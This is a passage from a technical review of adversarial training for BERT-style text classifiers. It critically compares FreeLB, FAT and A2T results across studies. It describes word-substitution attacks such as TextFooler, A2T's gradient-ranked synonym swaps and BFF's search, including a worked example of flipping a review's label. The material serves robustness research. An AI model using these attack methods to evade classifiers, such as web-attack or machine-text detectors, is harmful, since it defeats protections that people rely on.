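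It is also unclear how small the earlier budgets were. Li and colleagues give 0.01 as a typical value and cite FreeLB for it. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses FreeLB as a baseline, reports following its original settings, and lists budgets of 0.15 to 0.6. The FreeLB paper does use 0.01 in its 2,000-step robustness test, but there it means 1% of the length of the text's whole embedding vector. If budgets of 0.15 and above were already normal, the top row of the table shows an unusually weak version of the method. PGD made over 90% of its gain under TextFooler between 0.01 and 0.1, below that range. Only FreeLB's later rise, from 36.1% to 45.8%, might then reflect a larger budget than usual.

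Li and colleagues then varied the number of steps with the projection removed, calling the resulting methods PGD-K++ and FreeLB++. Clean accuracy peaked at five steps for both. Accuracy under attack peaked at 10 steps for PGD-K++ and 30 for FreeLB++, then fell. They argue that a short search covers too little of the space around a text to prepare the model for a strong attack, while a long search ends at points that no longer resemble the text, and training on those points harms the model.

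FreeLB++ probably tolerates more steps because it trains on every point along the perturbation path. If Li and colleagues used their library's default step size, PGD-K++ at its best setting trained on a single point up to 0.35 from the original embeddings. FreeLB++ at its best setting trained on points up to 0.92 away, but their average distance was at most about half that, and the nearest points barely differed from the original embeddings.

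With these longer searches, FreeLB++ kept 51.5% accuracy on AG News and 45.3% on IMDB under TextFooler, the highest scores in the benchmark for that attack. Training on AG News used 30 steps per update, each with a full forward and backward pass, so it took roughly 30 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning over the same number of epochs.

### Fast Adversarial Training

Yang, Liu and He proposed a method that needs much less computation, Fast Adversarial Training (FAT), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*. It uses only one gradient step, which makes it the method most similar to FGM among those tested thoroughly against word swaps.

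They justify using a single step with a measurement on 1,000 IMDB reviews. For each review, they computed one shift with a single step and another with several, then compared the signs of their coordinates. The signs agreed in over 90% of coordinates, whereas unrelated shifts would agree in about half. The comparison ignores the size of each coordinate, so it shows that the shifts have similar directions but not how similar their lengths are.

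Shifts for the same text also changed little from one epoch to the next, with 77–97% of the signs staying the same. FAT takes advantage of this by starting from the previous epoch's shift, $\delta'$. With $s$ for the embeddings of the text, as before, a training step runs as follows:

1. Each coordinate of the starting shift $\delta_0$ gets the same sign as in $\delta'$ and a small random size. The whole starting shift has a length of at most 0.05.
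2. The model computes the gradient $g$ at $s + \delta_0$ and takes one step of length $\epsilon = 0.2$, which gives $\delta = \delta_0 + \epsilon\, g/\lVert g\rVert$.
3. The optimiser lowers $L(\theta, s + \delta, y)$.

FAT differs from FGM as Miyato and colleagues defined it mainly in the third step, where it leaves out the loss on the original text. The model never trains on unaltered embeddings, but its clean accuracy matched that of ordinary fine-tuning on IMDB, at 95.0%, and was slightly higher on the two other datasets. FAT also takes the gradient at the starting shift, not at the original embeddings as FGM does.

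Storing the previous shifts takes memory. An average IMDB review has 268 words and BERT uses 768 numbers for each, so 25,000 training reviews require storing over five billion signs.

Yang, Liu and He trained BERT on IMDB, AG News and QNLI, a task in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. They attacked 800 test texts from each. The scores are accuracies under TextFooler:

| Training | Epochs | IMDB | AG News | QNLI |
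|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 10 | 24.5% | 20.5% | 5.3% |
| PGD, five steps | 10 | 26.3% | 37.2% | 28.1% |
| Flooding-X | 10 | 40.5% | 42.4% | 27.9% |
| One step, random start | 30 | 67.3% | 60.8% | 44.8% |
| FAT | 30 | 70.8% | 62.3% | 48.3% |

Flooding-X, from Liu and colleagues, uses no perturbations. It sets a floor $b$ for the training loss and replaces the loss $J$ with $|J - b| + b$, so training raises the loss whenever it drops below the floor. This is meant to stop the model from fitting the training texts too closely.

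FAT's lead is smaller under the other attacks but still clear. On IMDB, its accuracy was 55.1% under BERT-Attack, against 32.3% for Flooding-X, and 75.0% under TextBugger, against 62.3%.

Most of the gain in robustness doesn't depend on reusing the previous epoch's perturbation. One-step training with a random start, the version nearest to FGM, reached 67.3% on IMDB. Starting from the previous epoch's perturbation instead raised the score in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and attack, and lowered it on AG News under BERT-Attack and TextBugger. Yang, Liu and He call this initialization "crucial", but its largest gain was 5.3 points, on IMDB under BERT-Attack, where one-step training with a random start had already beaten ordinary fine-tuning by more than 29 points.

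They also tried recomputing the shifts only every second or third epoch and reusing them in between, which cut training time by a quarter and a third, respectively. Accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB dropped from 70.8% to 68.8% and 64.0%, respectively, while on AG News and QNLI it changed by less than three points.

Finally, they ran GBDA, a white-box attack, which can read the model's parameters. TextFooler tries substitutes one after another, while GBDA keeps a table of word probabilities for each position and uses gradients to adjust the whole table at once.

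| Training | IMDB | AG News | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.4% | 0.4% | 16.3% |
| Flooding-X | 40.0% | 16.3% | 47.8% |
| FAT | 46.8% | 26.5% | 42.3% |

FAT also helps a great deal against GBDA, so its robustness isn't limited to attacks that use only the model's output. But its accuracy on IMDB was 24 points lower under GBDA than under TextFooler, and Flooding-X beat it by 5.5 points on QNLI. Flooding-X never perturbs embeddings, yet it can evidently match FAT in some settings, which makes it harder to credit FAT's scores to the perturbation.

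### Perturbation or longer training

Yang, Liu and He compare FAT with ordinary fine-tuning, PGD and Flooding-X under TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger, but they copied the figures for those three methods from Liu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues attacked their own random sample of 800 texts and trained every model for 10 epochs, while FAT was trained for 30.

Training FAT for more epochs than PGD is fair in terms of compute, because both use 60 backward passes per text. Five-step PGD needs six per epoch for 10 epochs, and FAT needs two per epoch for 30. Ordinary fine-tuning had only 10 passes per text, so any difference between it and FAT could come from the perturbation or from training three times as long.

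PGD and ordinary fine-tuning can be compared fairly using the copied figures, since both ran for 10 epochs in the same study. PGD added 23 points on QNLI and 17 on AG News, but less than 2 points on IMDB. In Liu and colleagues' other tests, it added 6 points on the short film-review sentences of SST-2 and half a point on MRPC, where the task is to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. On this evidence, perturbing the embeddings makes a classifier harder to attack, but how much harder varies greatly with the data.

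That leaves most of FAT's advantage on IMDB unexplained, where one-step training with a random start beat PGD by 41 points. Yang, Liu and He suggest that this is because one step gives nearly the same shift as several, and because FAT could run for more epochs in the same time. But if the shifts are nearly the same, the extra epochs have to explain nearly all of the difference. Differences between the two sets of experiments may also have contributed. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, PGD raised accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler by 16 points, so the copied PGD score may come from an unusually weak run.

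Yang, Liu and He varied FAT's $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 1.0. Robustness was best at 0.2 and fell significantly at much larger values, while clean accuracy began to drop above 0.4. Even the worst setting was well ahead of every copied baseline, so a tenfold change in perturbation size mattered less than whatever differs between FAT's experiments and those of Liu and colleagues. The experiments lack a control with no perturbation, which would be ordinary fine-tuning for 30 epochs.

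They varied the number of epochs for FAT itself from 10 to 40, and robustness rose quickly at first. After 30 epochs it levelled off on AG News and QNLI and fell slightly on IMDB, which they attributed to the shifts becoming too similar from one epoch to the next. These results confirm that long training is essential to the method, but they do not show that long training works only in combination with the perturbation.

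Ordinary fine-tuning seems to become slightly more robust as it runs for longer. Liu and colleagues tracked accuracy under attack during training on SST-2 and found that Flooding-X reached by its fifth epoch about the level that ordinary fine-tuning had at the end of its tenth. Any rise during ordinary fine-tuning was small, since its final level was only 10.8%. Longer training also tends to make a classifier more confident, and Wang and Lin point out that extreme confidence can hide from an attacker which word swaps are working.

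Zhu and Rao (2023), in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, give a reason to expect long training to have the opposite effect. They trained BERT on SST-2 for 100 epochs with FreeLB and two related methods, and tracked the loss on texts perturbed with PGD. The loss fell to almost zero on the training texts within a few epochs, but rose on the test texts as training continued. They conclude that the model memorises the perturbed training texts instead of learning to withstand perturbations in general.

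The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. A loss can rise without any additional errors if the model becomes more certain of its wrong answers. Zhu and Rao also attacked the embeddings while tracking training, whereas Yang, Liu and He attacked the words. Zhu and Rao warn that robustness to one kind of attack may not carry over to the other. Still, their result makes it risky to assume that 30 epochs would suit other datasets as well as they suited these three.

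### Tests by other researchers

At least one independent test of the original FreeLB has found gains similar to those Li and colleagues reported. Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, used the same limits on attacks as Li and colleagues. Under TextFooler, FreeLB raised BERT's accuracy from 36.8% to 49.9% on AG News and from 11.9% to 28.9% on IMDB. With RoBERTa, the gains were 11 and 18 points. Li and colleagues had found gains with BERT of 12.5 points on AG News and 19 on IMDB.

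Undefended BERT kept 36.8% accuracy on AG News in one study and 19.1% in the other, under what should have been the same attack. The 51.5% reported for FreeLB++ is therefore hard to compare with the 49.9% that Hoang and colleagues measured for plain FreeLB. FreeLB++ gained 32 points over its study's baseline of 19.1%, while FreeLB gained 13 points over 36.8%.

Other tests found much smaller gains. Zhu and Rao ran FreeLB with 10 steps and a nominal limit of 1, which raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 only from 7.0% to 8.9%. With DeBERTa on AG News, accuracy rose from 12.6% to 26.0%. On SST-2, Wang and Lin found a similarly small gain with PGD, from 6.6% to 8.7%.

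Neither study tested a large perturbation, although the limit was 1. Zhu and Rao used steps of 0.01 and a starting shift of at most 0.02, so their shifts could not exceed 0.12. Wang and Lin used the TextDefender defaults, which allow 0.20. These results count against the idea that embedding perturbation protects a classifier regardless of its settings, but they don't refute the claim that it does so with 30 steps. However, 0.20 is almost exactly FAT's budget, and Wang and Lin trained for only four epochs. Their small gains would be expected if FAT's success comes mostly from long training, though SST-2 is not among the datasets on which FAT succeeded.

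Zhu and Rao also failed to reproduce the benefit of flooding. On SST-2, BERT trained with flooding but without adversarial training had between 4.1% and 7.5% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 7.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues had reported that Flooding-X raised accuracy from 10.8% to 34.9% on the same task. The Flooding-X figures come from the same study as FAT's other baselines, so this disagreement is another reason to rerun those baselines.

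In the most recent work, from June 2026, Abouzaid and colleagues still chose the original FreeLB with three steps as their adversarial-training baseline, rather than FreeLB++ or FAT.

*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) describes catastrophic overfitting, a known failure of one-step training on images, in which a model's robustness to PGD collapses during training. Stronger random noise at the start of each step can prevent it. FAT might be at risk because it uses one-step training for many epochs, and its starting shifts become less random as they follow earlier ones. A complete collapse is unlikely, since FAT kept 26–47% accuracy against GBDA, an attack that takes many gradient steps. But Yang, Liu and He compared one-step and multi-step shifts only on models trained with ordinary fine-tuning or PGD. Repeating the comparison on a model after 30 epochs of FAT would show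 whether a single step still finds the direction in which that model is weakest.

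## A2T and training on substituted words

Before Yoo and Qi proposed A2T, researchers were already attacking trained models, adding the texts that fooled them to the training set with their original labels, and training again. Because attacks were slow, researchers usually ran them only once. A2T makes the attack fast enough to repeat before every epoch, so each new batch of altered texts targets the model's current weaknesses.

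### The training schedule

In image recognition, adversarial training generates new examples for every mini-batch, the small group of inputs behind each update. This is hard to do with text because most attacks rely on a neural network of their own, which competes with the classifier for graphics memory. The sentence encoder in TextFooler takes up to 9 GB. Yoo and Qi therefore alternate between attacking and training:

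1. The model trains for one epoch on the original texts.
2. The program shuffles the training set and attacks one text after another until it has enough successes to equal 20% of the training set. It skips texts on which the attack fails.
3. The model trains for one epoch on the original texts and the altered ones together.
4. Steps 2 and 3 run twice more, each time with a new attack on the current model.

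A2T trains on one altered text for every five originals, a ratio of 20%, so altered texts make up a sixth of each epoch. The loss gives altered and original texts equal weight. Yoo and Qi chose the 20% ratio after early trials. When they later varied it from 0 to 100% on IMDB, 20% gave the most robust model.

The IMDB training set used for A2T has 20,000 reviews, and the target for each round is 4,000 altered reviews. Against an undefended BERT, the attack succeeds on 42.9% of test reviews. At that rate, it would have to try about 9,300 training reviews to reach the target. After A2T training, it succeeds on 12.7%, so a round would end after trying all 20,000 reviews with only about 2,500 altered ones. The rates on training texts may differ, but a round probably produces fewer altered texts as the model becomes more robust.

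### How the attack chooses words

The attack begins, like FGM, with one forward and one backward pass, which gives a gradient for the embedding of each word. It then measures the size of each gradient by adding up the absolute values of its coordinates:

$$I(x_i) = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} L(\theta, x, y) \rVert_1$$

$e_i$ is the embedding of the word $x_i$. If the model splits a word into pieces, the attack averages over the pieces. A large $I(x_i)$ means a small change to $e_i$ could change the loss a lot, so the attack tries to replace that word first.

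A2T uses the gradient only for this ranking. Unlike FGM, it does not use the gradient's direction, so reversing the sign of every gradient would leave the ranking unchanged. It measures the effect of a substitution by putting the new word into the text and running the model.

For each word in the ranking, the attack looks up the 20 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings. A neighbour qualifies as a substitute if it passes three checks:

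- It has the same part of speech as the original word.
- The cosine similarity between the two words' counter-fitted vectors is at least 0.8.
- The cosine similarity between the sentence encoder's vectors for the original and altered texts is at least 0.9.

The attack keeps the substitute that most lowers the probability of the correct label, then moves to the next word. It stops when the label changes, when it has replaced 10% of the words, or when it has used up its query budget. The budget is 200 queries during training and 2,000 when Yoo and Qi use the same attack to test a trained model. A budget of 200 would be too small for TextFooler on an average IMDB review, because its deletion-based ranking alone takes about 240 queries.

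As an illustration with invented numbers, take the ten-word review "The plot is thin but the acting is truly wonderful". The classifier gives the correct label, positive, a probability of 90%. If each embedding had only two coordinates, the four largest gradients might be these:

| Word | Gradient | Size |
|---|---|---|
| wonderful | (−0.30, 0.20) | 0.50 |
| thin | (0.25, 0.10) | 0.35 |
| acting | (−0.08, −0.10) | 0.18 |
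| truly | (0.05, −0.10) | 0.15 |

The attack starts with "wonderful". Suppose three neighbours pass the checks. "Marvellous" lowers the probability of the positive label to 86%, "fantastic" to 83% and "terrific" to 71%. The attack keeps "terrific", although the classifier still classifies the review correctly, and moves on to "thin". "Slim" lowers the probability to 58% and "slender" to 46%, which flips the label. The attack stops after trying five substitutes, before reaching "acting" or "truly". "The plot is slender but the acting is truly terrific" then joins the training set, labelled positive.

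The TextAttack library's code for *A2T* lets the attack replace up to 10% of a text's words or four words, whichever is greater. It can therefore replace 40% of the words in a ten-word review, where a strict 10% limit would allow only one replacement. The code also skips stop words such as "the" and never changes the same word twice.

### What the attack costs

TextFooler took 17,268 seconds to attack a BERT classifier on 1,000 IMDB texts, while A2T took 5,988. Yoo and Qi also timed a version of TextFooler that ranks words by gradient, which took 8,760 seconds. Ranking by gradient therefore accounts for three-quarters of the time saved. Other changes account for the rest, including a sentence encoder that needs a tenth of the memory and is based on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT.

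A2T is fast for a word-substitution attack but slow compared with ordinary fine-tuning. At six seconds per text, attacking 4,000 reviews would take 6.7 hours, whereas Liu and colleagues timed an epoch of ordinary fine-tuning on IMDB at under 18 minutes. The smaller query budget shortens the attacks during training, and several graphics processors can share the work, but A2T almost certainly still takes much longer than FGM, which only doubles the time of a training step.

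### Results against new attacks

Yoo and Qi trained BERT and RoBERTa on four datasets: IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes, 30,000 reviews from Yelp, and SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They then attacked 1,000 test texts from each dataset. The table gives the success rates of attacks on BERT after ordinary training and after A2T training.

| Attack | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | Yelp | SNLI |
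|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T's own | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

The IMDB results support Yoo and Qi's main claim that A2T training also protects against attacks not used in training. PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet and PSO uses HowNet, so the model has learned more than to ignore one list of substitutes. A2T also raises BERT's accuracy under TextFooler attack from roughly 14% to 32%. With ordinary training, BERT classifies 94.0% of the original reviews correctly, and 15% of those remain correct under attack, compared with 94.5% and 34% after A2T training.

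The claim is much weaker on the other datasets. Counting RoBERTa as well, the success rate fell in 30 of the 32 combinations of model, dataset and outside attack, but often very little. It fell by more than a tenth of its original value in all eight IMDB combinations but in only four of the other 24, and three of those four involved PSO. BERT's two-point rise under TextFooler on Yelp could be chance, since RoBERTa's rate there fell from 74.5% to 68.7%, but there is no sign that A2T protected BERT from TextFooler on that dataset.

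The SNLI results suggest one reason. A2T's own attack became far less successful on SNLI, so the model did learn to withstand the substitutions that A2T permits. But TextFooler has looser constraints, and on a short sentence it can replace a large share of the words with candidates that A2T would reject, producing texts unlike any in the training data. This can't be the whole explanation, because Yelp reviews are much longer than SNLI sentences and TextFooler did just as well against the defended BERT on Yelp.

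Some of A2T training's benefit on IMDB may not come from the attack. Yoo and Qi also trained models on about the same number of extra texts from SSMBA, which masks random words and has a language model fill the gaps. SSMBA doesn't search for texts that fool the classifier, yet it lowered the success rate of A2T's attack on BERT from 42.9% to 29.5%, over two-fifths of the reduction that A2T training achieved. Training on reviews translated into German and back lowered it to 33.1%. On the other three datasets, both methods changed BERT's rates by less than a tenth. Yoo and Qi did not run TextFooler, BAE, PWWS or PSO against these models, so it is unclear how much of A2T's protection from these unfamiliar attacks on IMDB would also come from ordinary augmentation.

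### Old adversarial texts and fresh attacks

When TextFooler attacked the A2T-trained IMDB model directly, it succeeded 66% of the time. The model did much better on altered texts that had already fooled the ordinarily trained BERT. Yoo and Qi collected 1,000 such texts per attack, and the A2T-trained model correctly classified 94.0% of those from TextFooler.

The collected texts were made to fool the original model, before retraining. An attack stops as soon as the label flips, so its output is often only just on the wrong side of that model's decision boundary. In the example above, the classifier gave the altered review a 46% probability of being positive. A retrained model that scores "slender" slightly more positively would classify the review correctly. But an attacker facing the retrained model would see that the label had not flipped and go on to replace "acting".

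On Yelp, the A2T-trained BERT correctly classified 87.2% of the old TextFooler texts, but a fresh TextFooler attack succeeded slightly more often than before the defence, so the first test can be misleading. Any retraining moves the decision boundary somewhat, so a second BERT with ordinary training and a different random seed would probably also classify many of the old texts correctly. Without that comparison, we can't credit A2T with the 94%.

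Yoo and Qi used the same collected texts to measure the distance between BERT's vectors for an original text and its altered version, taken just before the final layer. A2T training shortened the average distance for all six attacks they tried, which they take as a sign that the model has learned to treat the two versions alike. But this measurement does not include the substitutions that a new search would find.

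### Substitutes from a language model

A2T-MLM is a variant of A2T that takes substitutes from BERT's masked-word predictions instead of from counter-fitted embeddings. It keeps the gradient ranking and the other checks but doesn't require a minimum similarity between the original word and its substitute. Its attack succeeds against an ordinarily trained BERT on 76.6% of IMDB reviews, compared with 42.9% for A2T.

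Training on that stronger attack did not give a better defence overall. It lowered the attack's own success rate on IMDB to 48.3%, and on the other three datasets it protected BERT from BAE, which draws its substitutes from the same kind of prediction, better than A2T did. But it made BERT more vulnerable to TextFooler, which uses counter-fitted synonyms, raising that attack's success rate from 85.0% to 88.2% on IMDB and from 55.9% to 67.7% on Yelp. With RoBERTa on IMDB, however, A2T-MLM reduced TextFooler's success rate from 95.2% to 72.9%, while A2T reduced it only to 82.4%.

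The two variants also affect accuracy on unaltered text differently. A2T-MLM lowered it for both models on all four datasets, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points. A2T raised it in six of the eight cases, by 0.2 to 0.5 points, and lowered it slightly on SNLI. Yoo and Qi found a similar pattern when they tested models on datasets the models had not been trained on, such as an IMDB model on Yelp. A2T improved accuracy in six of eight cases, and A2T-MLM reduced it in seven. Yoo and Qi argue that A2T-MLM reduces accuracy because masked-word prediction often proposes words that change the meaning, so the model trains on wrong labels.

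### Attacking once or throughout training

*Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (Ivgi and Berant, 2021) compares repeated attacks with a single round, which Yoo and Qi did not do, though it uses different attacks from theirs. In its offline version, an attack runs once against a trained model, and a new model then trains on the original and altered texts. In the online version, the attack runs against the current model at every training step, and its output makes up half of each batch. A2T falls between the two because it renews its altered texts once per epoch.

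They used TextFooler and an attack of their own, BFF, which can find combinations of word swaps that a greedy search misses. BFF keeps every variant it has scored in a queue and always continues from the one with the lowest probability for the correct label, so it can return to an earlier variant. In one of their illustrations, the best first swap lowers the probability to 0.60, but no further swap from there fools the model. The second-best first swap lowers it only to 0.65 but leads to a variant at 0.40 that fools the model.

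The experiments used BERT on SST-2 and IMDB, and RoBERTa-large on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. A text counted as robustly classified only if neither BFF nor TextFooler fooled the model with 2,000 queries each. The last column gives training time on IMDB as a multiple of the time for ordinary fine-tuning.

| Training | SST-2 | IMDB | BoolQ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
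| Ordinary | 80.5% | 41.2% | 50.0% | 1 |
| FreeLB | 82.1% | 62.5% | 55.8% | 1.8 |
| Eight random variants per text | 83.3% | 60.9% | 61.3% | 8 |
| TextFooler, once | 83.5% | 49.0% | 61.5% | 56 |
| BFF, once | 84.6% | 54.3% | 62.3% | 60 |
| TextFooler, throughout | 84.0% | 67.4% | 65.3% | 58 |
| BFF, throughout | 85.3% | 78.9% | 68.7% | 271 |

The comparison between the two TextFooler rows is the strongest evidence for repeating the attack. On IMDB, attacking throughout training gave an accuracy 18 points higher for almost the same training time. On BoolQ, it gained about 4 points but took three times as long to train, and on SST-2 it gained half a point.

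SST-2 leaves little room for improvement because its sentences are short and the substitution filters are strict. A sentence has only about 28 permitted variants on average, while an IMDB review has more than $10^{64}$. Ivgi and Berant tightened the filters after seeing TextFooler replace "compelling" with "unconvincing" in a favourable review. The strict filters also explain why their undefended BERT keeps 80.5% accuracy under attack on SST-2, while Zhu and Rao measured 7.0% under TextFooler.

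Attacking the model once, rather than throughout training, also protects mainly against the attack used. Ivgi and Berant tested the IMDB models against each attack and found that a single round of TextFooler raised accuracy under TextFooler from 70.2% to 77.5%. Accuracy rose by only 2.6 points under BFF and by the same amount under a genetic algorithm, and it fell from 73.1% to 67.7% under random substitutions. Using TextFooler throughout training raised accuracy under all four attacks, by 8 to 20 points. All four attacks draw on the same synonym dictionary, so this experiment shows protection against new search methods but not against new sources of synonyms, which Yoo and Qi did test.

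Adding eight variants of each text with randomly substituted words, without any attack, beat a single round of either attack on IMDB in about a seventh of the time. On the other two datasets it came within about a point of both. Ivgi and Berant conclude that the common practice of attacking once "seems misguided". They also drew 1,000 random variants of each text during training and kept the most damaging one. This reached 68.5% on IMDB, slightly better than using TextFooler throughout, but took 249 times as long as ordinary training.

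Ivgi and Berant also describe FreeLB as far behind the search-based attacks, but on IMDB it was far behind only those that run throughout training. It beat both single-round methods there with about a thirtieth of the computation, though it came last of all the defences in the table on SST-2 and BoolQ. The methods had little effect on clean accuracy on IMDB, which stayed between 93.4% and 94.2%.

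### Later tests

Few researchers have independently tested A2T as a defence, although *SemRoDe* (2024) still called it the leading method for word-level adversarial training. *LimeAttack* (2023) introduces an attack that uses only the classifier's final label, not its probabilities. The attack had some success against BERT classifiers trained with A2T on short film reviews. ASCC, a defence that trains on mixtures of the embeddings of a word's synonyms, protected the classifiers better. None of the seven existing defences in Wang and Lin's 2025 benchmark trains on substituted words.

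Researchers have more often borrowed A2T's attack to test other models. Its strength matters for the defence too, because a model can only learn from the altered texts that the attack finds. Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Adversarial Attack on Pre-trained Language Models as Sequential Decision Making*, ran it against BERT alongside TextFooler and BERT-Attack, with common constraints for all three:

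| Attack | IMDB | Yelp | AG News | Rotten Tomatoes | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 89.9% | 88.3% | 53.7% | 58.5% | 70.8% |
| TextFooler | 88.7% | 90.5% | 66.2% | 80.5% | 84.3% |
| BERT-Attack | 88.2% | 89.8% | 74.6% | 83.2% | 81.9% |

A2T's success rate is close to that of the other attacks on long reviews but much lower on short texts. Fang and colleagues suspect that A2T succeeds mainly on the texts that are easiest to attack. If so, A2T training on short texts would lack the harder cases that TextFooler finds, which fits the poor results of A2T training on Rotten Tomatoes and SNLI. The success rate also depends heavily on the constraints. A2T succeeded on 89.9% of IMDB reviews in this table but on only 42.9% in Yoo and Qi's own test.

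A2T-MLM, the stronger variant, has also been used in web security. *WADBERT* (2026) describes a BERT-based detector of attacks on websites, which A2T-MLM fooled more often than TextFooler, BERT-Attack or two other attacks did. The test did not check that the altered web requests remained valid, so it is uncertain whether they would still have worked.

Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, trained models to detect hate speech, then political bias, then gender bias, and tested them on all three at the end. For BERT, making 10% of the training data adversarial lowered the success rate of A2T's attack from 33.1% to 26.4% on gender bias and from 29.7% to 28.2% on political bias. It raised the rate on hate speech from 21.6% to 25.3%.

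Even these mixed results may be unreliable, because the published figures contain errors. For GPT-2-large under TextFooler, every number is the same with and without adversarial training. For BERT on hate speech, Turbal and colleagues list an attack success rate of 87.1%, but the fall in accuracy from 78.3% on clean text to 30.4% under TextFooler implies a rate of 61%.

Studies in other languages have tested attack-based training but not A2T itself. In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) trained five models on Bangla text produced by every type of attack in their test, including word swaps and paraphrases. Each attack then succeeded less often. Since the models had trained on all of these attacks, the result doesn't show that they would resist a new one.

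In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) tested five models against word swaps proposed by a masked language model. Adversarial training raised accuracy under this attack by 6 points for AraBERT, which had been the most robust, and by 16 to 28 points for the others. It lowered clean accuracy by 1–2 points and increased training time by 25–40%. The paper doesn't separate the attacks used in training from those used in testing, so these gains may also be limited to attacks seen in training.

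The most promising recent result comes from GREATER, a method that extends A2T's idea of attacking the model as it learns. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, object that A2T needs the model's gradients, which are unavailable for a commercial system that returns only its output. This limits A2T as an attack on someone else's classifier but doesn't affect developers who train their own. GREATER takes gradients from a freely available substitute model and trains an attacker together with a classifier that recognises machine-written text.

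GREATER lowered TextFooler's success rate against the classifier from 72.3% to 6.1% and that of A2T's attack from 45.5% to 5.1%, without training on either attack. As in Ivgi and Berant's experiments, randomness alone produced much of the reduction. RanMask, which hides random words and runs no attack during training, lowered the two rates to 17.4% and 11.2%. GREATER's own attack was the strongest in the comparison, and Li, Zhang and colleagues found that it still succeeded 46.1% of the time against the classifier trained on it.

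## Whether an embedding perturbation can stand in for a word swap

The argument that a model trained on embedding perturbations will also withstand word swaps holds only if attackers' swaps move the embeddings a short enough distance to stay within the region the model trains on.

### How far swaps move the embeddings

Suppose an attacker replaces 20 words of a 200-word review, the 10% that benchmarks usually allow on IMDB, and each replacement moves its word's embedding by a distance $d$. By Pythagoras, the whole input moves by $\sqrt{20}\,d \approx 4.5d$. The budget $\epsilon$ limits this same total distance. A perturbation of size $\epsilon$ spread evenly over the text moves each word by only $\epsilon/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.07\epsilon$. Even if it were divided equally among just the 20 words the attacker will replace, it would move each by only $0.22\epsilon$.

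*Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Wang and He, 2022) reports an average distance of 1.48 between words in BERT's embeddings before fine-tuning. Twenty swaps of that size would move the input by 6.6 (1.48 × √20). The table shows the longest shift each training method allows and how close together synonyms would have to be for 20 swaps to fit within it.

| Method | Longest shift | Largest $d$ for 20 swaps |
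|---|---|---|
| FGM, $\epsilon = 1$ shared by a batch of 32 texts | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| FAT | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| FreeLB, $\epsilon = 0.6$ | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| FreeLB++, 30 steps | 0.92 | 0.21 |

Synonyms are presumably closer together than words in general, but they would have to be 7 to 37 times closer to fit within the perturbation. Attacks that swap fewer words are easier to cover. Attacks on an undefended BERT change four or five words of an IMDB review on average, which moves the input by about $2.1d$. FreeLB++ would cover a change of that size if $d$ were below 0.43.

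*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) points out that the model classifies with different vectors from the counter-fitted ones, so the similarity limits in attacks do not help estimate $d$.

A measurement on BERT-tiny, a much smaller model, gives a rough lower limit on the distance between word embeddings. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares each of the model's 30,522 word pieces with its nearest neighbor, using the largest difference in any single coordinate. The median is 0.106. The Euclidean distance can't be smaller than this and is probably several times larger, because it combines the differences in all coordinates. If synonyms in the full-sized BERT were only 0.106 apart, 20 swaps would still move the input by 0.47, nearly twice FAT's longest shift, though FreeLB++ can shift it that far.

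In the original FGM experiments, the perturbation was too small to turn even one word, "great", into its nearest neighbour. Miyato and colleagues normalised their embeddings, so a typical vector with 256 coordinates has a length of about 16. After adversarial training, the nearest neighbour of "great" was at a cosine distance of 0.159, which for vectors of that length is a Euclidean distance of $16\sqrt{2 \times 0.159} \approx 9$. The perturbation for the whole review was limited to a length of 5.

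With BERT, some word swaps have no equivalent embedding perturbation, however large the perturbation budget. If an attacker replaces a one-piece word with a word that BERT splits into two pieces, every later piece moves one position later. Embedding-perturbation training never changes the number of pieces.

Enlarging the region until it reaches other words creates a different problem, because most of the larger region doesn't correspond to synonyms. In *Towards Robustness against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) projected word vectors onto a plane and drew the smallest circle containing all of a word's substitutes. The convex hull of the substitutes, the shape a rubber band would make around them, filled only 8.4% of the circle on average. The mismatch is far worse in the full space, where the hull of a word and eight synonyms has at most eight dimensions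 and so takes up none of the volume of a 300-dimensional ball.

*SemRoDe* shows which words are nearest to points elsewhere in the perturbation ball. It shifted the embeddings of a news item in about 30 large steps and replaced each shifted embedding with the nearest word, which turned "Tiger Woods already lost out on the majors" into "Tiger Woods strong lost partners love the majors". It found that the defence got worse when training used so many steps that words often changed.

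Covering word swaps is therefore very unlikely to explain the gains from FGM or FAT. A larger budget covers more swaps, but FAT's robustness falls as its budget rises above 0.2, which also counts against this explanation. FreeLB++ could still cover a few swaps if synonyms are several times closer than average.

### Other explanations for the gains

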